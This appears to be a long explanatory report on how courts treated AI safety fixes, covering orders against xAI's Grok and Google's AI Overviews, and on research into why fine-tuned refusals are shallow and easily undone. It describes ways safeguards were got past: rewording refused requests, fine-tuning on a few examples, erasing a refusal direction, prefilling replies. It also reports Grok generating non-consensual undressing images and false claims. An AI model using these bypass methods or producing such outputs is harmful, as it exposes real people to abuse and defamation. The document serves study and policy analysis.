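On March 26, 2026, the judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images with a function that wholly or partly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. The judge also banned making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing, in the Netherlands, images that count as child pornography under Dutch law. X Corp. and XIUC may not offer Grok on X while Grok violates these bans. For X Corp., which does not serve the Netherlands, this applies only to the undressing of Dutch residents, because the judge had no jurisdiction over images of fictional people distributed abroad.

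Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. If it breaks a ban that applies to it or fails to send the confirmation, it owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million per company, or €30 million for all three.

When a penalty is charged for each day with a violation, a fix has to prevent nearly all violations to reduce the penalty much. If Grok produces an average of λ forbidden images a day, independently of one another, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e^−λ. At 100 images a day, practically every day counts as a violation. A fix that prevents 99% of them lowers λ to 1, but about 63% of days still count. To reduce that to one day in a hundred, xAI would have to prevent 99.99% of the images, lowering λ to about 0.01. In practice, xAI would probably pay for fewer days than this, because Offlimits would have to learn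 of an image before it could claim anything.

Because the ban refers to a "functionality" that undresses people, xAI could still argue that a stray image that slips past working safeguards is a malfunction and falls outside the ban. But the judge tied the penalties to the result, remarking that xAI and XIUC will owe nothing if they make it impossible to generate and distribute the images, as they claim to have done.

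Whether the order covers what Grok does or what it could do also matters for testing. The order bars X from offering Grok while Grok acts in breach. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, summarises the ban as lasting as long as someone can still exploit Grok to generate illicit content. Suppose Offlimits tests Grok with a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to the test. If Grok generates an image of the colleague undressed, Offlimits has shown that Grok does not check for consent, but the order allows that image. The result would be enough to keep Grok off X on the Observatory's reading, but on the order's own wording Offlimits would still have to argue that Grok must be doing the same to people who have not agreed.

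Fine-tuning could not teach Grok to refuse only the requests that the judge's order covers. A photograph does not show whether the person in it has consented or lives in the Netherlands, and a user's request shows this only if the user is honest. xAI can train Grok to refuse to undress any real person, which goes further than the order, or it can build a check on consent outside the model. Offlimits (2026) concludes that, since Grok does not verify where people live, xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. That is a reasonable prediction of what xAI would have to do, but an imprecise statement of the law, because the judge limited this ban to people living in the Netherlands.

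### Grok after the judgment

There appears to be no public record of an appeal by xAI or a claim for penalties by Offlimits. This is weak evidence that the fix worked, because Offlimits may have stopped testing, the parties may have settled privately, and the order does not require anyone to publish the written confirmation.

More is known about the weeks before the judgment, partly from xAI itself. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that this was the company's first case of this kind. xAI says he used two accounts to do this between December 8, 2025 and February 18, 2026, and reworded his requests when Grok refused them (PCWPlus, *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt*). February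 18 is four weeks after the safeguards of January 20, but the dates alone do not show how many of his attempts after the safeguards succeeded. If any did, xAI's lawsuit contradicts what its lawyers wrote to Offlimits in March.

Other proceedings against Grok continue. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into the chatbot. Her request names a measure as well as a result, whereas the Amsterdam order names only a result. The word "permanent" would raise the question of what happens when xAI replaces the model. The European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok on January 26, 2026. Writing in December, more than ten months later, Vergnolle describes it as a test still to come for the EU's rules on large platforms. By comparison,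 Offlimits got its order five weeks after applying for it.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes for search users, with links to web pages that are supposed to support them. On January 20, 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word. On January 26, the same search produced a different overview with similar accusations. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that was about another business and did not mention the publisher.

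The publisher and one of its subsidiaries sent Google a warning on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10, the search still returned a text with similar main points. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts.

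Google told the regional court, LG München I (2026), that the overview had been revised by machine learning and that the disputed text could no longer be called up in that form. German law requires a risk of repetition for an injunction of this kind, and Google argued that after the revision there was no such risk and no urgency. This is close to the defense an AI company would offer after fine-tuning, although Google did not say what the revision consisted of.

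The court rejected it on May 28, 2026. It accepted that the overviews vary and that the disputed ones did not appear, "at least at present". But Google had not signed a penalty-backed undertaking to stop, which is the usual way to remove the risk of repetition in German law. Even on Google's own account, the court also could not rule out with certainty that the algorithms would display the same statements again.

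Probably no company that uses a language model to write its answers could offer such certainty, but the court had good reason for caution in this case. The overviews of January 20 and January 26 already differed before anyone had complained, so the disappearance of one text proved little. If a false accusation appears in 5% of searches, ten searches in a row will miss it about 60% of the time. An overview also depends on the web pages that the search finds, so it can change, and change back, without any change to the model's weights. In Google's favor, the new overview corrected the original mistake instead of merely leaving it out, which looks more like a repair than chance. But the court could have told the difference only if Google had explained what it had done.

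The court also treated the overviews as Google's own content, rejecting Google's argument that it only displayed information from other people's websites. The overview contained new conclusions in its own wording, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. The court therefore denied Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that host what others write. According to the court, Google could catch such errors by comparing an overview with the pages it is based on. Google had not done this even after the complaint. Such a comparison is a safeguard outside the model's weights, so it would keep working after the next round of training. Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but they submitted no evidence for this.

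The injunction is much narrower than the one in Amsterdam. It lists the accusations Google may not make about the publisher, such as luring customers into subscription traps or demanding money they have already paid, and refers to the overviews in which they appeared. The court refused to forbid two other statements. The judges did not consider the first, that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, damaging enough to make Google prove it. The second did not appear in the overviews. The same court had already ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics in GEMA v. OpenAI, a case that depended on what a model had memorized.

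### One false post in Hamburg

The Hamburg order is older and simpler. On August 6, 2025, Grok's account on X answered a German user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on public money. The list included the campaign group Campact, which according to the post got a large share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

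On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) forbade xAI to spread the claim, under threat of a fine for each violation. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was plausibly true, but it submitted nothing on this point when given the chance to respond. It made no difference to the judges that an AI had written the post. Grok tells users that its statements are based on facts, which the judges thought makes people more likely to believe it, and xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its account.

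The post was still online when the court ruled, almost seven weeks after it appeared. xAI could end the violation Campact complained of by deleting the post, but that would leave the model unchanged and Grok just as likely to repeat the claim to somebody else. The order refers to one particular post, but under the German rule on acts with the same core, a second post with the same false claim could well violate it too. The order came before any enforcement, so it doesn't show whether xAI deleted the post. The legal database that published the order lists as unknown whether it became final.

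### What would have counted as proof

None of these courts accepted a technical fix as proven, but only two companies tried to prove one, and both offered little evidence. xAI submitted a description of its safeguards and a rerun of prompts it already knew. Google submitted a changed overview and cited "machine learning". Neither gave a violation rate or explained whether it had retrained a model, added a filter or changed something else, though xAI's lawyers did mention input filters and the restriction to paying users, both system-level safeguards. No order prescribes fine-tuning or any other method. The three cases are evidence of how judges treat assurances, but they don't show that fine-tuning failed, because it isn't clear that either company used it.

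The judges in Amsterdam and Munich relied on financial penalties where they lacked technical proof. A penalty-backed undertaking would probably have saved Google from the injunction, although the court would have learned nothing from it about how the overviews work. A company that is sure of its fix can sign one at little expected cost, since it pays only if the forbidden statement returns. Judge Messer reasoned in much the same way about xAI's penalties. But a refusal to sign is weaker evidence that a company doubts its fix than it seems, because Google may have been confident about the current version of its system and still unwilling to vouch for every later one.

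Judges also have reason to be wary of a company's own risk assessments. X has published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on the network as a "low risk item".

So far the companies have had to dispel a doubt created by their own earlier outputs. But if Offlimits or the Munich publisher sought penalties or fines for a breach of its order, it would normally have to show that a particular forbidden image or statement had appeared after the order. xAI did not convince a judge that its safeguards worked, but it may never owe a penalty if Offlimits cannot find such an image.

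## How deep safety training goes, and why later training can undo it

The Munich court could not rule out that the false statements about the publisher would come back, and that worry has a technical basis when the fix consists of fine-tuning. Researchers have repeatedly taken a model that refused harmful requests, trained it further on something else, and found that it refused far less often. Many explain this by calling safety training "shallow", but they use the word in different senses. It can mean that training mostly changed the first few words of a reply, that the change sits in a small part of the network, or that the model behaves differently but knows as much as before. A fix could be shallow in one of these senses but not the others.

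### What "shallow" means and how researchers measured it

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight Meta model with 7 billion weights, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The model's base version answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but that rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model's training text contains many refusals, and a text that begins like a refusal usually continues as one. Training can therefore produce most of the visible safety by changing only the opening words of a model's replies.

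To see whether safety training takes this shortcut, they compared the two models' predictions position by position:

D_k = Σ_v P(v | x, y₁…y_{k−1}) · log [ P(v | x, y₁…y_{k−1}) / Q(v | x, y₁…y_{k−1}) ]

Here x is a harmful request and y is a harmful answer to it, which another model wrote. P and Q are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model, respectively, give to token v in position k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D_k, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose that at the first position the base model gives 90% to a helpful opening and 10% to a refusal, while the trained model gives 1% and 99%. Then D₁ is about 2.2. If at the twentieth position the base model gives 90% to continuing the harmful answer and the trained model gives 88%, D₂₀ is about 0.002. The researchers found that the divergence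 was much higher in the first few tokens than later for both Llama and Google's Gemma.

The way developers train models explains this pattern. People who write example replies for training don't write ones that start to explain how to build a bomb and then stop to refuse. When a model is then trained with rewards on its own replies, it has already learned to open with a refusal and almost never begins a harmful reply, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

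Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked inside the network instead. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction in that space. In 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights, erasing this direction made the models answer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

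A single direction probably doesn't fully explain refusal, however. With the direction erased, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its standard one, so something else in the model could still produce refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds that different kinds have different directions, although they share a common core. Several components of refusal remained after the researchers erased a direction.

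The claim that behavior changes while knowledge stays covers two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of the forbidden subject, such as how a poison works. Whether training can remove that knowledge is a question about unlearning. The other is the model's recognition that a request is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which some attacks stopped a model from refusing while its internal signal of harm remained. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), this signal grows stronger as the model gets further into a harmful reply, though it shows clearly only when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn.

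### Does shallow mean unreliable?

"Shallow" describes where training changed a model. It doesn't measure how often the forbidden replies appear, which is what a court wants to know. Llama-2-7B-Chat is shallow by the position-by-position measure, yet it gave harmful answers to at most about 1.5% of the direct harmful requests.

A model's violation rate is q × h, where q is the probability that a reply gets past its opening refusal and h is the probability that it then goes on to do harm. Shallow training makes q small but leaves h large. Qi and colleagues measured something close to h by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with part of a harmful answer. The model went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases when given five tokens of that answer and in 57% when given forty. If q were one in 1,000, an invented figure, the model would give a forbidden reply about once in 2,000 requests. After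 extra training that reached deeper into the reply, the same measurement gave between 2.8% and 4.5%, which with the same q would mean about one forbidden reply in 30,000 requests. A model's own slips may not resemble the openings that the researchers supplied. Still, the calculation shows why depth matters even if nobody attacks the model, and why a shallow fix with a tiny q can beat a deep one with a large q.

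How large q gets depends partly on the product. Some developer interfaces let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, and unusual settings for the random draw also make a non-refusing opening more likely. A company can withhold both options from users of a consumer chatbot, but those users can still reword their requests.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, object to drawing conclusions about safety as a whole from findings about refusals. They accept that localized refusal circuits support the idea that some refusal behavior is a separable module, but they deny that this shows all of safety to be a filter added on top, and they limit the findings to the models and settings that researchers tested. The objection has force in a case like the Raines'. OpenAI's clinicians wrote supportive replies as well as judging them, and recognizing over a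 long conversation that a user is in danger is more complicated than opening a reply with "I cannot". The measurements above don't show how deep that kind of training goes, but OpenAI couldn't cite the objection as evidence that its own fix is deep.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

So far the weights have stayed the same. The stronger reason for doubting a fix is what happens when somebody changes them.

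Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main models. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, made the model answer nearly any harmful request. Ten examples that taught the model to put obedience first, but contained nothing openly harmful, had much the same effect. Ordinary collections of harmless instructions also weakened its refusals, though less.

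In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, the effect of harmless training data varied with the dataset and the model. Training on summaries of dialogues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's violation rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Database queries raised it to 15.4%, and mathematics problems only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate rose from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9% after the same three kinds of training. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised both models' rates above 80%.

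Harmless examples can weaken refusals because each one shows a request followed at once by help. Training on them makes helpful openings more probable, and nothing in the data limits that change to harmless requests. If refusal depends on the same few opening tokens, a small shift there can be enough to undo it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether the damage comes from a few unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts directly with safety, as some researchers had proposed. They trained only on the 100 examples with the least conflict, which they selected by two methods. Under one method these examples did less damage than random ones, but the violation rate still rose to between 53% and 71%, so leaving out the conflicting examples did not preserve refusals.

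Their main experiment resembles the situation of a company that has just completed a fix. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Every model with extra training then scored 0% on the test, the best possible score. Next they trained the models on harmless instructions, either by changing all the weights or by a lighter method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

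| Model in Guo and colleagues' test | Violation rate before | After 100 harmless examples, all weights | After 100, LoRA | After 5,000, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
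| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

A perfect score before the update therefore did not predict the score after it. The two models with 256 extra safety examples even ended up worse than the models without any. But training all the weights also cut Llama's score on a test of general knowledge from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a developer would probably notice before releasing the model. LoRA left that score almost unchanged and damaged refusals far less, at least with 100 examples.

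The damage was also easy to repair. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the violation rate back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, fifty were enough. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harm, but that this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. They found that the internal signal for refusal still rises through the layers, but a stronger signal for compliance now overtakes it. Copying the final layer's activations from the undamaged model restored 96.9% of the margin in favor of refusal. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next token. They also point out that forcing a reply to begin with an apology made the damaged models much safer, but Qi and colleagues had shown that this works on a base model too, so it is not evidence that earlier safety training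 survives. The quick repair is better evidence that it does. These results all come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

### Why training drifts toward the damage

It remains puzzling that training on arithmetic affects refusals at all. A model has billions of weights, so training can move them in billions of independent directions, and safety seems to depend on only a few of these. In one earlier experiment, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. Moving the weights in a random direction should therefore nearly always leave safety almost unchanged.

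Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, reply that training moves neither at random nor in a straight line. Their theory has three conditions:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: safe behavior depends on a few directions in the space of weights, and even a small move along them does a lot of damage.
2. Initial orthogonality: the new training sets off almost at right angles to those directions, so it looks harmless.
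3. Curvature coupling: the path of training bends as the weights change, and it bends toward the sensitive directions.

When all three hold, the drift into the sensitive directions grows in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the path bends. The damage grows with the square of the drift, multiplied by λ, the sensitivity in those directions. Early in training, the damage is therefore at least proportional to λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the law held throughout a training run, the damage a tenth of the way through would be one ten-thousandth of the final damage, and a developer who tested the model then would find nothing wrong.

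This theorem describes the start of training, and its simplest form assumes a model that was perfectly safe beforehand. The experiments support parts of it. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and they computed how far seven kinds of training moved the weights along them. This measure mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. They did not measure whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

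To measure harm, the researchers had another model grade replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before this training. Training all its weights on mathematics problems raised its score to 1.38, while dialogue summaries raised it to 1.77, bad medical advice to 3.65 and openly harmful examples to 4.51. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.42 after training on just 100 mathematics problems. But Llama trained with LoRA on the summaries or the mathematics scored 1.10, no worse than before, so the researchers' claim that such degradation is unavoidable goes further than their results.

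### The pull back to earlier behavior

Springer's theory explains how new training can reach safety-critical weights. Two other accounts are attempts to explain why the model tends to return to its old behavior instead of developing a third kind.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A program of limited size does best overall by favoring the larger body of text. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller set of safety data, and D₃ a still smaller set that someone adds later. Their theorem is that, as D₃ grows, the compression of D₂ worsens faster than that of D₁ by a factor of about |D₁|/|D₂|. If there were 100,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the safety training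 would give way about 100,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

|D₁| · ΔD_KL,₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔD_KL,₂

ΔD_KL,ᵢ is the change in the divergence between the model's predictions and dataset i, and the size of each dataset acts as the stiffness of its spring.

In their experiments on models of several types and sizes, performance on the safety data fell quickly at first, then more slowly once the model neared its pretraining behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. That is discouraging, because the models behind products like ChatGPT are large and pretrained on a lot of data. But the factor |D₁|/|D₂| is not a forecast, because the theorem treats the model as if it compressed all three datasets together, whereas a developer trains on them one after another and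 usually gives the last one a good deal of influence.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the effect of a training step into two forces. The driving force is the pull of the new examples. The rebound force comes from the model's own current predictions and works against whatever state the model has reached. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound force is

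R = −a · Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) · Σ nᵢ²

where a is the probability that the reply turns out well, pᵢ is the probability of token i given that it turns out well, and nᵢ is the probability of token i given that it turns out badly. In a well-behaved model, a is close to 1 and the first term dominates. Its size depends on how varied the good replies are. If they all start with the same token, Σ pᵢ² is 1. If they start with ten tokens in equal proportions, it is 0.1, and the force against the safe state is a tenth as strong.

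To test this, they trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed template to replies in many styles. The narrower the set, the faster the model lost its safety in later training, even when that training contained only harmless instructions. A company under a court order may be tempted to train its model on one refusal or one crisis message that its lawyers have approved. That wording may be the easiest to defend in court, but later training would probably undo it more easily than a varied set of replies.

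The rebound works in both directions. A model trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of harmless training. But some trace of the earlier training remained. The researchers trained models toward a behavior, reversed the training until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models learned in the last one. Elasticity alone does not explain this, because if it did, models with the same score would respond alike to the same training. So two models can do equally well on a behavioral test while one of them is much closer to relapse, and a monitor who sees only their replies can't tell which. Huang and colleagues say their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't measure the two forces, which are too complex to compute in a real model. They studied small amounts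 of training on models with up to 8 billion weights, and are not sure that the theory holds at industrial scale.

### Training that goes deeper

If ordinary safety training leaves the later part of a harmful reply untouched, a developer can train on that part too. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then switches to a refusal. This is the extra training that lowered h from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%. On one test set, it also cut the success rate of an automated attack that adds disruptive text to a request from 65.6% to 19.0%. The general quality of the model's replies hardly fell. The deeper training also held up better when the model was later fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke it, although in several cases less completely.

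The order of the training examples also seems to matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard method across three models. Between the 20th and the 100th token, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, during pretraining, by inserting a short label after each passage of text to mark whether it was safe. The labels were meant to teach the model to check its own writing and stop if it turned harmful. They then tested what a customer with access to a fine-tuning service could do. After training on mathematics problems, their model with 1.7 billion weights answered 0% of harmful requests. After training on harmful examples, it answered 7%, while two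 comparison models answered more than 75%.

These results depended on the provider, which mixed a few dozen safety examples into the customer's data and began each reply with the marker that triggers the self-check. When Li and colleagues removed both measures, as anyone with the weights could, violation rates rose to 20.75% after harmless training and 79.5% after harmful training.

The same researchers tested whether clean pretraining data would be enough. They built an artificial world of drugs and effects, and removed every text that explained how to cause a harmful effect. A small model trained on the remaining facts could still work this out, and after some harmless fine-tuning it answered 43.2% of requests for this information. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these answers, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

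Another defense restricts the later training. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a reply. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama's violation rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. After training on dialogue summaries, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the model learned to summarize almost as well with the penalty. If Springer and colleagues are right, defenses that only protect a fixed set of directions will weaken as the path of training bends, so this result may not extend to much longer training. The defense also works only if whoever runs the training applies the penalty.

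Tamper-resistant training would have to work without such cooperation, by making the weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes. None of the methods above achieves this. Another candidate, circuit breakers, trains a model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it begins to produce something harmful. Ulurmak and Kurban note that attacks through other parts of the model's internal activity may still bypass it.

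### Who could undo a fix

Strangers can undo a fix only if they have the weights. With an open-weight model, they don't even need to retrain it, since Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights directly can nearly eliminate refusals. The developer also can't require users to apply a penalty or mix in safety examples when they fine-tune, so a court-ordered fix made by fine-tuning lasts only as long as each user chooses to keep it. This threat hardly matters for a hosted product, because the company keeps the weights.

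Customers of a fine-tuning service have only partial control over the training. They choose the examples, but the company runs the training and hosts the result, so it can reject data, limit how far the weights move, add safety examples and test the customer's version before switching it on. Screening the data is not enough. In 2023, Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful. They told OpenAI before publishing, and their result doesn't show how well such services are protected now. In any case, a customer's training produces a separate version of the model and doesn't change the one behind ChatGPT.

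When a court orders a fix to a hosted product, the most serious threat to that fix is the company's own next update. OpenAI retrains its models for many reasons that have nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. Its April 2025 update unintentionally made ChatGPT sycophantic, and an update meant to improve the model's coding ability could likewise weaken a court-ordered refusal. If the company moves to a model trained from scratch, the fix is lost with the old weights. The company then has to repeat the safety training, whether or not the order was written to cover successor models.

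This danger is probably smaller in practice than the laboratory results suggest. Guo and colleagues trained only on harmless examples. A developer preparing an update can also include safety examples, and Guo and colleagues found that ten of these repaired the damage. The company can also compare the new version with the old one and hold back an update that fails the comparison. The rate of 85.7% after 100 examples therefore does not predict the rate for the next version of ChatGPT.

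Under an effort standard, a company that tested its fix once, then updated the model several times without testing again, would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps, because repeating the test and adding a few safety examples takes so little work. An order could require the company to repeat the test before it releases any change to the weights, including changes made for other purposes.

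## Whether a fix covers requests worded differently

If a judge forbids ChatGPT to encourage self-harm, the ban applies whatever the user types, including requests that nobody thought to put in the test the company repeats before every update. The company fine-tunes the model on perhaps a few thousand examples. It can't train on every possible request, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of only 20 tokens. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many. So the fix has to carry over from the examples to requests the model wasn't trained on.

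### From examples to other wordings

Suppose the company trains the model to give a safe reply r to a request x. One small training step moves the weights in the direction that most increases the log-probability of r. For some other request x′, the same step changes the log-probability of the safe reply by roughly

Δ log P(r | x′) ≈ η · [g(x) · g(x′)]

Here η is the size of the step, and g(x) lists how much a slight increase in each weight would raise log P(r | x). The product in brackets multiplies the lists for x and x′ entry by entry and sums the results. If both requests depend on the same weights in the same way, the product is large, and the model learns the safe reply to x′ almost as well as to x. If they depend on different weights, the product is near zero, and the training has almost no effect on the reply to x′.

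Whether a fix covers a reworded request therefore depends on how similar that request is, inside the network, to the requests used in training. This similarity often follows meaning, which is why fine-tuning works at all, but it can also follow vocabulary, tone, tense or language. It decreases gradually, so no clear line separates the requests a fix covers from those it doesn't. A developer can test a particular request, but the result is only weak evidence about the next one.

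For *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers gave safety training to an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3. They then tested it on only the harmless parts of the harmful training requests, such as an ordinary event or a plea for help. The model refused some of these too, but less often the further the researchers reworded them from the original request. Fewer refusals of harmless requests are welcome, but the pattern suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse whatever resembled its training examples. If so, the model may answer a harmful request that is worded in an unfamiliar way.

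Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested rewording on a larger scale. They paraphrased 2,000 harmless requests that look risky, ending up with about 10,000 prompts. They turned off random sampling, so chance could not explain why a model accepted one wording and refused another. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, two small open-weight models, each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. The researchers measured how differently each model had processed a refused prompt and the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning. The difference passed their threshold for severe inconsistency in 40.9% of Mistral's refusals and 0.4% of Qwen's, so two models with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in how consistent their refusals are.

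The study has weaknesses. Most of the models were small or old, a program counted replies as refusals if they contained words like "sorry", and the loose similarity check may have let through paraphrases that changed a prompt's meaning. All the prompts were meant to be harmless, so the study is only indirect evidence about harmful ones.

Filters outside the model are also sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports safety scores from Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta, for refusals that differed only in phrasing. One plain apology averaged 0.98, close to the original refusal's 0.999, but on at least one prompt the two scores differed by 0.96. Differences that large must be rare, or the average would be lower, but an order that forbids every violation also covers rare cases.

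### Evidence that the training carries over

OpenAI's October 2025 update is strong evidence that a fix can work well beyond the examples used to train it. OpenAI estimates that inadequate replies in real use fell by 65% in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, by the same amount in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Users choose their own words, so a drop of this size can't come from memorized test questions. OpenAI credits the drop for psychosis and mania to the model update, while the self-harm figure also reflects added safeguards.

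On the hard test conversations, compliance rose more for psychosis and mania (from 27% to 92%) and for emotional dependence (from 50% to 97%) than for self-harm (from 77% to 91%). OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so these scores partly measure how well it learned the guides. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired replies about self-harm and 39% fewer about psychosis and similar conditions. These figures are more modest than OpenAI's automated scores but don't contradict them, because the clinicians used a different model as their baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

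Behavior also improved outside the target area. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of safe responses rose in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content, including sexual exploitation (from 78.5% to 91.0%) and nonviolent crime (from 72.0% to 80.0%), and fell slightly for extremism. The model also became somewhat better at resisting known jailbreaks (requests designed to get around safety training). These gains could be generalization, although OpenAI may have trained on those subjects in the same update.

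A better test uses wordings that the developer has kept out of training. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It had automated attackers write jailbreaks, and half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data. Astra refused at high rates. It also resisted attackers that adapted over several turns better than earlier models did, and OpenAI had kept those attackers out of training too. The fixed tests covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, so they support the training method more than any particular fix for self-harm. On self-harm, OpenAI reports significant gains in conversations where no single message reveals the user's intent.

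Failures in ordinary traffic look very rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9973% of the model's replies would comply with the self-harm policy even without filters, which leaves 27 violations per million. OpenAI made this estimate by having the model rewrite the last reply in real conversations. As with Napster's error rate, the figure depends on which replies are counted. If all 27 violations were replies to the roughly 500 messages per million that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the violation rate for those messages would be about 5%. The two estimates come from different dates and use different definitions, so this is a rough upper figure.

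Outside testing has also produced mixed results. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Anthropic's chatbot Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signaled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and held firm if they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it often misjudges whether to inform, listen or refer the user to someone else.

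### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months before the company reported the improvements, acknowledges the main weakness: its safeguards work best in short exchanges, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

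The model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but the text it uses to predict the next token grows with every user message and model reply. After 200 messages, even a familiar question follows a long history that may not resemble any of the training examples. The model also tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so a bad reply makes another one more likely.

Anthropic has published figures that separate these effects. It tested its models on single messages that clearly indicated risk and on conversations of many turns. It also had the newer model continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. It left out the system prompt, so the results are closer to the effect of training alone.

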